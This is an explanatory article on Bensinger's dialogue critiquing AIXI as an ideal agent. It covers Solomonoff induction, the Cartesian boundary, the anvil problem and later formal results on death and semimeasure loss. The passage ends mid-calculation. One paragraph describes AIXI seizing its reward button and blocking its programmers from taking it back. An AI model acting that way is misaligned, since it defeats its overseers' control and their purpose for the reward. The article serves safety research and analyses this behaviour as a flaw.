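# "The Problem with AIXI": Rob Bensinger's dialogue on agents that stand outside their world

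## AIXI and the origin of the dialogue

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) is a dialogue about whether AIXI, the best-known mathematical ideal of an intelligent machine, is a good ideal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed AIXI from 2000 onwards. It is an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, learns from what it observes, and always takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. No physical computer could run it, but Hutter offered it as a definition of perfect intelligence to guide the design of machines that people can build. Bensinger argues that AIXI is a bad guide because its mathematics places the agent outside the world it learns about. A real machine is a physical object that a falling weight can crush or an engineer can rewire, and he holds that AIXI cannot reason properly about such events when they affect its own hardware.

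The dialogue appeared on 18 March 2014 on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and artificial intelligence, as the fifth and last post in a sequence. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020), the page that now collects the posts, describes their subject as the open problem of building an algorithm that predicts well from data while treating itself, its inputs and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. *Bridge Collapse* appeared a month before the dialogue, on 18 February. *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the post immediately before the dialogue, outlined the case against AIXI and left the likely repairs for the dialogue.

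In *The Problem with AIXI*, a character named "Rob" presents the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), along with some of Bensinger's own. A second character, "Xia", defends AIXI, and says at the start that Xia is fictional and that Xia's opinions need not match those of Hutter or any other AIXI theorist. A shorter version without the illustrations assigns the roles in the same way. The dialogue form lets Bensinger move quickly through objections, but when Xia concedes a point, AIXI's real defenders have not necessarily conceded it. Three AIXI researchers commented on drafts, and Bensinger posted their remarks anonymously. One called the dialogue "way more thoughtful than the average critic of AIXI" and complained that it read like a raw transcript.

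### Solomonoff induction

AIXI gets its beliefs from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method treats data as a string of symbols, and each computer program that prints the string as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Before any data arrive, each program has a weight that depends only on its length and halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and a 13-bit program with 2⁻¹³, so the shorter one is eight times as probable.

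Suppose that the 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, while the 13-bit program alternates them for twenty symbols and then prints only 1s. After twenty alternating symbols, both programs fit the data, so the odds are still 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. If these were the only two candidates, the method would predict a 0 next with probability 8/9. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one gets all the probability. The method learns only by eliminating programs that the data contradict.

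The full method adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the data so far, of which there are infinitely many. In symbols, the probability of a string that begins with $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer (one that can run any program), $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ means any output that starts with $x$. Equivalently, $\xi(x)$ is the chance that $U$ prints $x$ first when coin flips supply its program.

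Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) explains that this predictor's total expected error is finite if some computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates the data. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to the next symbol and the true probability. The expected sum of these errors over an infinite future is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is roughly 347, plus a constant. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

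The guarantee holds only if the source of the data is computable. A similar bound on prediction errors then covers an agent that acts, but only for the results of actions it takes, not of those it could have taken. Accurate predictions also do not guarantee a high reward. A predictor whose forecasts do not affect the source will, in the long run, lose hardly more per prediction than one that knows the true distribution, but Hutter showed that no comparable bound on lost reward can exist for an agent that acts. His example is a pair of environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so an agent that does not know which environment it faces cannot do well in both. Hutter proved a weaker result for AIXI, that no other policy does at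 least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI joins Solomonoff's way of weighing hypotheses to a rule for choosing actions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole definition on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

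The line is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program representing a possible environment. It takes in AIXI's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ and outputs a series of percepts, each consisting of an observation $o$ (a camera image, say) and a reward $r$ (a number). The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output a given series of percepts in response to a given series of actions. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff's method. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the final cycle $m$, which the designer fixes in advance.

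Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the bracket. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. They must alternate because a later action can depend on earlier percepts, much as a chess player plans a different reply to each move an opponent might make. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the first action of the best plan.

To illustrate one cycle, suppose a robot can press a left or a right button and has two presses remaining. When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have printed a different one. Suppose two programs survive, one 10 bits long and the other 13, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, each press of the left button earns a reward of 1 and the right button earns nothing. Under the longer program, each press of the right button earns 5 and the left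 button earns nothing.

If AIXI presses left first and the shorter program is true, it will earn 2 in all. If the longer one is true, it will receive a reward of 0, rule out the shorter program, switch to the right button and earn 5 in all. The weighted average is 21/9, or about 2.33. Pressing right first earns 1 if the shorter program is true and 10 if the longer one is, for a weighted average of 2, so AIXI presses left. It needs no separate rule for curiosity because the calculation already includes the value of finding something out.

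### AIXItl

The sum over all programs makes AIXI uncomputable. A computer could approach the right answer by running more programs for longer, but it could not in general know when it had reached it. Hutter therefore also defined AIXItl, a version limited to programs of at most $l$ bits and to $t$ computing steps per cycle.

AIXItl first checks every possible proof up to a chosen length to find programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Since there can be about $2^l$ programs of that length, a cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, the factor $2^l$ is about 10³⁰¹, so AIXItl is computable only in principle.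 Measured by provable reward estimates, it does at least as well as any program within the length and time limits whose estimates have a short enough proof.

Neither AIXI nor AIXItl can find an exact copy of itself among the possibilities it considers. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable programs, and AIXI is not computable. For AIXItl, Rob explains in the dialogue that the agent is too big for its own space of small programs, but by Hutter's theorem the obstacle is running time, not length. AIXItl's text can be quite short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits, while running it takes about $2^l$ times as long as the limit $t$ allows. Rob's conclusion still holds. (The programs that AIXItl compares are also candidate policies with forecasts attached, so "hypothesis space" is a looser term here than it is for AIXI.) It is less clear whether lacking an exact self-model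 does much harm, because an agent might get by with a partial or approximate model of itself, as people do.

### The Cartesian boundary

The expression $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ separates AIXI from its world. The environment program $q$ receives actions as free inputs and can respond to them in any computable way, including by ignoring them. But the maxima that choose the actions are outside $q$, and nothing that happens inside $q$ can alter them. When AIXI plans for a later cycle, it assumes that the same rule, with the same memory of past percepts, will choose the action then. No environment program can represent the hypothesis that, from cycle 718 onwards, damage to a circuit board will make a different rule choose.

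Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. They share one tape for actions and one for percepts, and each has a work tape that the other cannot reach. Bensinger calls this Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, and describes a barrier through which "only sensory bits and action bits can pass." A robot's memory, by contrast, is stored in chips that heat, magnets and screwdrivers can reach.

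Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning that the agent exchanges actions and percepts with the environment. Later literature uses the word for agents made of the same stuff as their environment, and AIXI is not embedded in that sense.

### The three symptoms

In *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, Bensinger traced three kinds of bad behaviour to this boundary. He called the first immortalism. In the AIXI equation, only programs that keep printing percepts up to cycle $m$ contribute to an action's value. Bensinger concluded that AIXI would never expect its experience to stop, and would try to predict what it would see after its hardware was destroyed. The standard illustration is the anvil problem, which the short reference entry *Anvil Problem* credits to Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's words, AIXI and AIXItl will sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see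 what happens".

The second symptom, preference solipsism, concerns AIXI's goals. The equation has a term for the rewards that arrive in the percepts, but none for the state of the world. If a programmer rewards AIXI with a button, and AIXI learns enough about buttons and programmers, it will find that the surest way to a high total reward is to seize the button and stop anyone from taking it back. This isn't a mistake by AIXI's own standard, because its task is to maximize reward and holding the button does that very well. It is a problem for the people who meant the reward as a sign of something else they wanted done.

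The third is a lack of self-improvement. A physical approximation of AIXI would benefit greatly from faster hardware, though pure AIXI would not. On Bensinger's account, the approximation could learn the layout of its own processor in detail and still regard the processor as one more object in the environment. It would then have no good way to predict how changing the processor would affect its later decisions, and so no good reason to prefer upgrading the processor to damaging it.

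Hutter had raised the same topics two years earlier, in a list of questions about a robot with an AIXI brain at large in society, and his guesses were more optimistic. He thought that AIXI would probably improve itself, since this would increase its reward, and that it would probably not "take drugs" by hacking its reward system, since an early death would make its long-term total reward small. He guessed that whether it would commit suicide would depend on whether its upbringing had led it to expect heaven or hell. That last guess treats death as a change in the flow of reward, which is very close to what Bensinger means by immortalism. Hutter offered these guesses as hints about "essentially unexplored terrain" and proved none of them.

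### Why a flaw in an unbuildable agent matters

Nobody can build AIXI, but how safely it would behave still matters because Hutter called it a "gold standard" for practical general-purpose programs to aim at, and researchers had begun to aim at it. By 2012 an approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without prior knowledge of the rules. Better approximations will reduce errors caused by a lack of computing power, but they will reproduce any flaw in AIXI itself more faithfully.

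Bensinger praised AIXI as a productive piece of "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that we cannot yet build but can analyze exactly. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* takes a similar approach to AIXI-like agents. Because AIXI is completely defined, a critic can point to the term in the equation where something goes wrong, which is impossible with a vague description of intelligence.

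In the comments below the dialogue, Bensinger explained that an ideal learner should make mistakes only when it has seen too little, like a newborn that has never watched anything break. He argued that AIXI also starts from a biased prior, which favours false hypotheses about its own place in the world, and that no amount of experience would reliably correct the bias. Xia's proposed repairs, from careful training to changes in the hypothesis space, are attempts to show that experience or a small adjustment would be enough. Bensinger accepted, in a reply to a commenter, that his criticism "is very wrong" if AIXI begins without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

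## Rob's case that AIXI cannot understand its own body

Rob opens Bensinger's dialogue by claiming that AIXI lacks the self-modelling it would need to "entertain reductive hypotheses and assign realistic probabilities to them". A reductive hypothesis here is one in which the agent's memories and decisions are physical events in its hardware. Rob never lays out the whole argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

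1. A real machine stores its memories and runs its decision rule on hardware, so physical events can corrupt, improve or end them.
2. To act sensibly around such events, an agent must give realistic probabilities to hypotheses that describe these effects.
3. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that turn actions into percepts. None of them describes a change in the rule that chooses AIXI's actions.
4. Some programs come close, for instance by predicting that percepts will stop after an accident, but AIXI's preference for short programs makes them too improbable to guide its choices.
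5. Neither training nor small changes to the hypothesis space will reliably correct this.
6. AIXI is therefore a poor ideal for a machine that is part of the world it acts in.

The reasoning in the dialogue is informal throughout and proceeds by example, with Xia proposing one repair after another. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, later set out to prove that such failures occur, mainly in a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

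### Sensors on the hardware

Xia denies that AIXI lacks a self-model. If the shortest program that explains AIXI's percepts describes AIXI's hardware, AIXI will believe that description as it would any other. At worst, AIXI lacks data, and Hutter's equations don't limit what a designer can feed into its percepts. Xia proposes a scanner that reports a 0 or a 1 for each of the machine's transistors. With the scanner and a camera, the agent would learn how its computations correspond to its physical parts.

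Rob accepts that AIXI could predict every reading, but says that this doesn't affect his argument. Suppose one memory cell holds part of the record of cycle 40, and AIXI has learned that a magnet flips the cell from 0 to 1. It will correctly predict that the scanner will report a 1 once the magnet has passed. But when it plans for cycle 60, it will still assume that its memory of cycle 40 will be intact, whatever the cell contains by then. No percept, including further scanner readings, can revise this assumption, because it is part of the planning rule.

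A commenter called dankane thought that AIXI might solve this problem itself. It could notice a large computer, which dankane named BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own, and infer that its actions affect the world only through BRAIN. It could then test the idea by making a trivial change to BRAIN. It would not use an anvil for the test, because that would do great harm if the idea were true. Bensinger found the scenario reasonable but replied that BRAIN would "always be just a tool" to AIXI, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. AIXI would be less careful with a tool than with something it regarded as itself, and it would not expect changes to a tool to affect its mind in ways it had never experienced. As dankane answered, AIXI could still predict that without BRAIN its outputs would stop affecting its inputs, which seems reason enough for caution. That answer works well for total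 destruction, since people look after tools they cannot replace, but less well for partial damage, where BRAIN still produces outputs computed from a corrupted memory.

### Training with rewards

Xia next proposes correcting AIXI's behaviour without changing its beliefs. Hutter had suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a reward button when it does well. A trainer could lower the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift an anvil over its head, or raise the reward as AIXI backs away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI would then avoid these dangers without knowing they are deadly.

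Rob replies that some dangers give no warning until it is too late. Trainers can keep AIXI from falling off cliffs while it works on a cure for cancer by punishing it for going near one. But a robot that rescues stranded climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement can destroy it, and training exactly the right movements is much harder.

In Xia's best version of the proposal, AIXI would train for a long time under supervision. Trainers would make barely safe changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that its right arm slows down, until it had a good model of its own machinery. It would not need to face every danger in training, because Solomonoff induction is extremely good at generalizing. After encountering eight deadly things that hurt more as they came closer, AIXI should recognize a ninth. Rob worries that if AIXI tampers with its recent memories, it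 may forget both the tampering and the punishment for it. Xia proposes punishing the early steps towards tampering.

Rob does not dispute that AIXI generalizes well. But because its trainers give the punishments, AIXI learns to predict what they consider dangerous. If a threat is so exotic that AIXI expects them to overlook it, AIXI will expect no punishment and have no reason to avoid it.

Small punishments also fail to teach AIXI about permanent loss. Suppose AIXI has 10,000 cycles left and earns half a point in each, so it expects 5,000 points if it stays on top of the cliff. It assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that it would earn a full point per cycle at the bottom. Otherwise, based on its training, it expects to lose 10 points from a fall and then earn rewards as before. Jumping is worth 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 4,990, or about 5,040 points, so AIXI jumps. If it understood that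 a fall would otherwise end all its rewards, it would value the jump at only 100 points.

In this example, a punishment of 51 points would keep AIXI on the cliff. If AIXI thought the two hypotheses equally likely, the punishment would have to exceed 5,000 points. Xia suggests punishments that grow without limit as AIXI nears the edge, but withdraws the idea when Rob points out that an unlimited stake, however improbable, can outweigh every ordinary consideration. Rob estimates that a sufficient finite punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, in which case avoiding it might dominate everything else AIXI does.

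The scheme is also a bluff, since the great punishment would never come. AIXI will notice that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment, and will suspect that the punishments will stop when the hands are gone. When it has the chance, it will walk to the edge unsupervised and find that nothing happens. Xia is relying on AIXI to predict well enough to apply the lesson to new dangers, but an agent that predicts that well would also see through the bluff.

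These objections show that training cannot guarantee AIXI's safety in situations its trainers did not foresee, but not that a carefully trained AIXI would usually destroy itself. Cyan, another commenter, remarked that Cyan's children would long since have died or been seriously injured by this kind of mistake without their parents' precautions. Peterdjones argued that pain is also an imperfect way to learn, yet it keeps most people from doing suicidally stupid things. Bensinger answered that an AI that depended on such supervision would have trouble becoming more adaptable than its supervisors.

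### Learning from the deaths of others

People avoid many dangers they have never experienced because they have seen what happened to others. If Rob has never taken a hallucinogen, he cannot say in detail what it would do to him. But he can study its effects on mice and other people, infer what their altered brains are probably experiencing, and apply the result to himself. Xia asks why AIXI could not do the same. Human brains are computable, so AIXI can predict them at least as accurately as Rob can.

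Rob answers that he thinks of himself as one mind among many, while AIXI does not. AIXI could learn everything about how other brains fail and still have no reason to conclude anything about its own future. Even if it met a physically identical twin, neither could contain an exact model of the other or draw direct conclusions about its own computations from the other's.

Xia asks what AIXI would expect after the anvil hits. Rob finds this hard to say, but thinks an AIXI that has spent its life in a laboratory will probably expect to go on seeing it. If it has learned that its camera lens gets gritty, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. Xia replies that AIXI could at least learn that its actions achieve nothing when its motor is dead, and therefore that losing its body would be bad for its rewards. Rob suggests that AIXI might instead expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy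 without its clumsy body. He compares this to the belief that partial brain damage impairs the mind while complete brain damage frees it.

The telepathy reply is weak. As Tyrrell McAllister noted in the comments, people who believe that the mind escapes to a better place are far more confident of it than their evidence allows, and a Solomonoff inductor should weigh the evidence better. If every dent in its body has reduced AIXI's influence on the world, AIXI should expect a bigger dent to reduce it further. Rob has shown that AIXI could consider the telepathy hypothesis, but he gives no reason why AIXI should favor it.

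The commenter matheist challenged the argument about twins by imagining several AIXItl machines that watch themselves in mirrors and read one another's observations and rewards through a cable. After some years, matheist suggested, the simplest program that explains a machine's own percepts and its neighbours' might be one that computes them all in the same way. If an anvil then falls on one machine and its neighbours read garbage from the cable, they have reason to avoid anvils. A user called cromulented had answered a simpler version of the idea by saying that the destruction of one twin never interrupts the other's input, so the survivor receives only one more percept. That is true, but Solomonoff induction needs only a pattern in past percepts to predict a future one. AIXI can therefore learn from a twin's destruction without ever regarding the twin as another self, provided that the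 program covering all the machines is really the shortest.

### Repairs to the prior

If experience is not enough, a designer could change AIXI's initial hypotheses. Xia first suggests that this may be unnecessary, because AIXI plans only up to a fixed horizon. It expects percepts after that point but assigns them no value, which Xia considers practically the same as being dead. But the programmer sets the horizon in advance, and an accident can destroy the machine long before the horizon is reached.

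Xia then proposes deleting every hypothesis in which rewards continue after some reliable sign of imminent death and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Rob answers that deleting hypotheses with high rewards after a given clock tick would be easy but useless. A useful version would need to define "imminent death" in terms of percepts, so the programmer would have to list every series of camera images that might come just before a fatal accident.

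A stranger idea is to start AIXI's life in a simulated hell. AIXI would remember terrible experiences from before its body existed, expect to return to them if its body were destroyed, and so protect it. Rob objects that such a large false belief would affect AIXI's other beliefs. The shortest programs that produce both ordinary physics and a hell may differ from ordinary physics in many other ways, and AIXI would act on those differences too. Xia replies that Solomonoff induction would test these errors and discard them, but Rob points out that the hell was meant to be too frightening for AIXI to test. If AIXI never tests its fear, it may come to fear harmless activities as well. If it does test its picture of the world, it may work out that the hell was a chamber people once put it in, and that anvils have nothing to do with it.

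Xia's most serious proposal is to let AIXI represent death by adding a third symbol, 2, to the 0s and 1s that programs normally print. Rob objects that a new label changes nothing if AIXI still predicts ordinary percepts after it, so Xia also deletes every program that prints anything else after a 2. Xia adds that one might as well allow programs that halt, since a machine that stops supplying percepts is a fair model of a body that stops producing experiences.

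Rob replies with an argument from simplicity. For every program that reproduces AIXI's past percepts and then halts when the anvil lands, another reproduces the same percepts and continues. The halting program needs an extra instruction, which makes it longer and so less probable. AIXI's experience can't offset this, because AIXI has never seen its own hardware destroyed. Both programs have predicted everything equally well so far, and the one observation that could distinguish them would come too late. A program that prints DEATH forever is also longer and so less probable. Rob concludes that an inductor that has seen only 0s and 1s will never strongly expect a 2.

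Xia questions the word "never", saying that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff inductor should give a high probability to a program that continues 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Rob replies that a change from 2 to 0 is too mild to count, and that the end of a sequence is more like finding PINEAPPLE after 6, 4, 2. Xia answers that the endless zeros are enough, since an agent that expects only zeros after an accident has good reason to avoid it. In the shorter version of the dialogue, Rob admits this. His remaining point is that AIXI's observations up to the edge of a cliff will be a tangle, unlike a countdown, and that every run of zeros in them will have eventually given way to a 1 and every punishment will have ended.

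Rob imagines a person who keeps getting burned or cut in implausible ways while trying to make toast one morning. Nobody would conclude that one more attempt would end the universe, but that is roughly what a halting program means for AIXI. Bensinger explained in a comment that such a program describes a world in which everything ends, rather than one that continues without AIXI.

Rob began the exchange by saying that AIXI would never expect its experiences to end, and finished by saying that ordinary experience is very unlikely to lead it to expect this. Whether he is right depends on whether programs in which its experiences continue are shorter than programs in which they end. Cyan's intuition was that they are longer, because once AIXI knows how the world works, a program in which its experiences survive the anvil needs extra bits to make an exception for one piece of matter. Another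 commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program AIXI takes seriously must single out that piece of matter anyway, because AIXI's percepts come from it.

Both points are fair. A program that simulates a world and reads AIXI's percepts from a particular chip must specify which chip to read. What it prints after the chip is crushed depends on how its reading rule treats the debris. It might print noise or a constant, and it would presumably need more code to keep printing a view of the laboratory. Rob's comparison is convincing for a program that adds a halt instruction to an otherwise unchanged list of predictions, but much less so for a program that models the physics of the machine.

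### Deferring to a better reasoner

Near the end, Xia defends AIXI by arguing that any embedded agent Rob's side might build will presumably be computable, so AIXI already has it among its programs. A program could still reason about AIXI even though AIXI is not computable, just as mathematicians reason abstractly about uncomputable things and a brain can think about a galaxy. If the embedded agent predicts percepts better than other programs do, AIXI will raise that agent's probability and follow its forecasts. Xia adds that a large enough AIXItl contains a copy of Rob thinking about AIXItl.

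Rob replies that an agent can contain an expert without knowing when to trust it. An agent that ran every possible program without ever adjusting their probabilities would also contain a copy of Rob, but would ignore it. AIXI does adjust them, but a realistic program and an unrealistic one can have equally good records until the anvil falls, so AIXI favors the shorter one. He argues that for every program with a realistic view of the hardware, there is a shorter one that copies its account of the past and then predicts something unrealistic.

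Xia points out that AIXI's predictions beat those of any program in the long run. But that guarantee does not cover actions AIXI has not taken, such as dropping the anvil. The rest of Rob's reply assumes that the unrealistic program is shorter. If Cyan is right that a program needs a special exception to predict survival after the anvil drops, AIXI will favor the realistic program and follow its predictions without a further rule about which program to trust.

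### Missing and improbable hypotheses

Rob rejects the scanner and the lesson from twins on the grounds that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own memory or decision rule changes. He rejects the halting programs and the expert inside AIXI on different grounds, that AIXI has suitable hypotheses but assigns them too little probability. The difference matters because enough of the right evidence can make an improbable hypothesis probable, but no amount of evidence can do so for a hypothesis that AIXI lacks.

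Bensinger separated them more clearly when Cyan objected that naturalized induction, if it is a computer program, must be in AIXI's hypothesis space by definition. He agreed that the space includes programs that simulate human scientists, and even reasoners that correctly regard themselves as physical, but said it lacks a hypothesis that picks out AIXI as "me". In his words, "AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis." An indexical hypothesis is about one's own place in the world, as words like "I" and "here" are. Two identical robots in a factory could both have a complete plan of the building, with every robot marked on it, and neither could tell from the plan alone which robot it was. Bensinger wrote that AIXI's programs do include experts on AIXI, but that the trouble is that these seem unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability.

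An agent that lacks a belief about itself may still behave well. The commenter V_V described programs in which, after a certain action, AIXI's outputs no longer affect the simulated world and a physical machine inside that world acts instead. If that action drops an anvil on the machine, the rewards fall. Nothing in such a program identifies the machine as AIXI, but an agent that gave the program enough weight would avoid dropping the anvil. V_V thought the harder question was how AIXI would come to give such programs high weight in a world where some mistakes are irreversible, and suggested that innate knowledge and tutoring might help AIXI as they help people.

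Bensinger said that his criticism fails if AIXI eventually arrives at a conception of death. How much he conceded depends on what that conception must include. Cyan could not imagine what it is like not to exist, but knew that death would end learning and acting, and thought an AI needed to know no more than that. AIXI might reach this point, since it requires only the right predictions about percepts and rewards. Bensinger wanted hypotheses about a world that continues without the agent, because he saw an AI as a tool for improving the rest of the world. Cyan's conception would be enough to make AIXI avoid an anvil, but an agent deciding whether to sacrifice itself for something outside it would also need some idea of what happens afterwards and a reason to care about it.

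## Replies from AIXI's defenders on death and damage

AIXI's defenders accept that it is a dualist. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. They disagree with Bensinger about how much harm this does. An agent outside the game might still learn that certain moves end the game, and that might be enough for it to avoid being crushed by an anvil.

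### The specialists, Hutter and jimrandomh

One of the three anonymous specialists who read Bensinger's drafts saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving a blank observation and the worst possible reward forever. AIXI's programs cover every computable pattern of percepts, including that one. The specialist also addressed damaged circuits. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, damage makes the robot's right arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the left. A program in which the action's effect changes at that cycle can describe this. AIXI will believe that it chose left and will see the right arm move. The same reasoning covers any damage that amounts to a computable change in what the actions do, and the specialist thought that no agent could make sense of other damage.

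A second specialist expected an AIXI with a body to build an increasingly accurate model of that body, though never a perfect one, and noted that people don't fully understand themselves either. The specialist estimated the initial probability of dying at cycle $t$ as about $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$. Death at cycle 1,000,000 therefore starts out more likely than death at a nearby cycle whose number has no pattern. The specialist guessed that the right experience could push the probability arbitrarily close to 1, and called for a formal proof or disproof.

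The remaining specialist worried instead that agents like AIXI eventually stop exploring, which leaves them vulnerable if an environment that seemed safe later changes. But this lack of curiosity also partly protects them from dropping anvils on themselves. AIXI explores only as much as its expected reward justifies, which might make it easier to train.

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, summarized Hutter's view in a comment below Bensinger's dialogue. Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because an agent learns about its body by watching itself act. Just as people can see their hand as they write, AIXI would see the results of its actions, find patterns in them, and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores the actions. Rob's argument is about that part, so giving AIXI a camera does not by itself answer it.

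Hutter has also argued that people believed in immaterial souls for much of history and mostly got along fine. V_V, a commenter on the dialogue, similarly observed that religious people today wear helmets and spend heavily on staying alive, which goes well beyond obeying a ban on suicide. This shows that people can behave sensibly while holding a false theory of the mind, but not that the theory plays no part in keeping them safe, or that AIXI would have whatever else keeps them safe.

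The highest-scoring comment on the dialogue, by jimrandomh, proposed making the agent's utility depend on a model of the world, on the grounds that a design whose utility depends only on a sensory channel has already failed. The agent could then find itself in that model, jimrandomh argued, which would remove the problem of self-modelling and leave the hard problem of saying which worlds are good. Another commenter, Houshalter, could not see how to begin writing a program that finds a copy of itself inside an arbitrary simulated universe. Matheist added that an agent has immediate access only to its perceptions, so someone would still have to connect its utility to the world that causes them.

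*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's total reward with any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts, including histories that end. A designer could then set the value of death directly. But the function still ranks only the agent's actions and percepts, so an agent that cared about the world after its own death would need more than this change.

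### Programs that fall silent

The dialogue treats halting programs as an addition to AIXI, but the standard version already includes programs that behave much like them, printing percepts for a while and then computing forever without printing another. Bensinger acknowledged these programs in a footnote to the post before the dialogue, although he wrote in the main text of that post that AIXI's hypotheses don't include sequences that end. Nobody can filter these programs out, because no algorithm can decide in general which programs will keep printing.

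As a result, the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than one. If AIXI gives 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other, 0.1 is missing. For a history $h$ and an action $a$, this semimeasure loss is

$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h,a)$$

where $\nu(e \mid h,a)$ is the probability of percept $e$. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. Without a new percept, the agent has nothing to respond to and takes no further action.

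They compared this with a more explicit picture, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and where its reward is always 0. Every policy has the same value in both pictures, because the death state adds only zeros to the total. AIXI therefore doesn't need the extra symbol for death Xia wanted to give it. It will act as if death has a reward of 0, although its beliefs don't contain that number.

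Whether a reward of 0 is bad depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues first considered AIμ, a variant that knows its true environment from the start. If no reward is negative and some other action has a positive expected reward, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Suppose staying alive earns 0.6 per cycle. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which normally wouldn't affect an agent's choices, turns this into −0.4. But death still earns 0, so it goes from the worst outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues suggested that designers might use this to make a dangerously capable agent shut itself down, though they warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard.

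The results are less comforting when AIXI has to learn what its environment is like. Suppose every cycle carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI compares the accurate hypothesis with a safe one that predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but no deaths. Each time AIXI survives, the accurate hypothesis loses a tenth of its weight relative to the safe one. After 20 cycles it has 12% of its original relative weight, and after 50 about 0.5%. Only AIXI's death could count in favour of the accurate hypothesis, and AIXI cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero along the path it actually takes, however dangerous that path is. Rob was right to suspect that AIXI would draw the wrong conclusion from surviving.

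The result does not extend to actions that AIXI avoids. In an example by Martin and colleagues, AIXI can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff to certain death, and it never jumps. The hypotheses that cliffs are deadly and that they are harmless predict the same percepts for an agent that stays away from the edge, so AIXI's experience never favors one over the other. AIXI can therefore believe indefinitely that a jump would kill it. It becomes sure of its immortality only by taking risks and surviving them. But the example assumes that AIXI initially believes the jump is dangerous enough to avoid, so it does not explain where that belief comes from.

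Semimeasure loss may also have little to do with death. In their paper on ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that they knew of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide. A program that simulates a laboratory and waits for the next reading from a crushed chip would wait forever, so its output would stop when AIXI died. But a program can also get stuck on a difficult calculation when AIXI is in no danger.

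Wyeth and Hutter proposed reading the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent would then assume the worst continuation. When the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as the death reading, but otherwise the two can recommend different actions. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a risky one earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Under the death reading, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the cautious agent assumes it will keep earning 1 per cycle after the percepts end, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

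### How many bits keep AIXI safe

Suppose that AIXI expects 100 points if it leaves an anvil alone. If it drops the anvil on its own hardware it will get 101 points if it survives and 0 if it dies. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that only two programs fit its experience so far. The mortal program falls silent after the anvil lands, and the immortal program keeps supplying percepts. If $p$ is the probability of the mortal program, AIXI drops the anvil when

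$$101\,(1-p) > 100, \quad\text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{101}.$$

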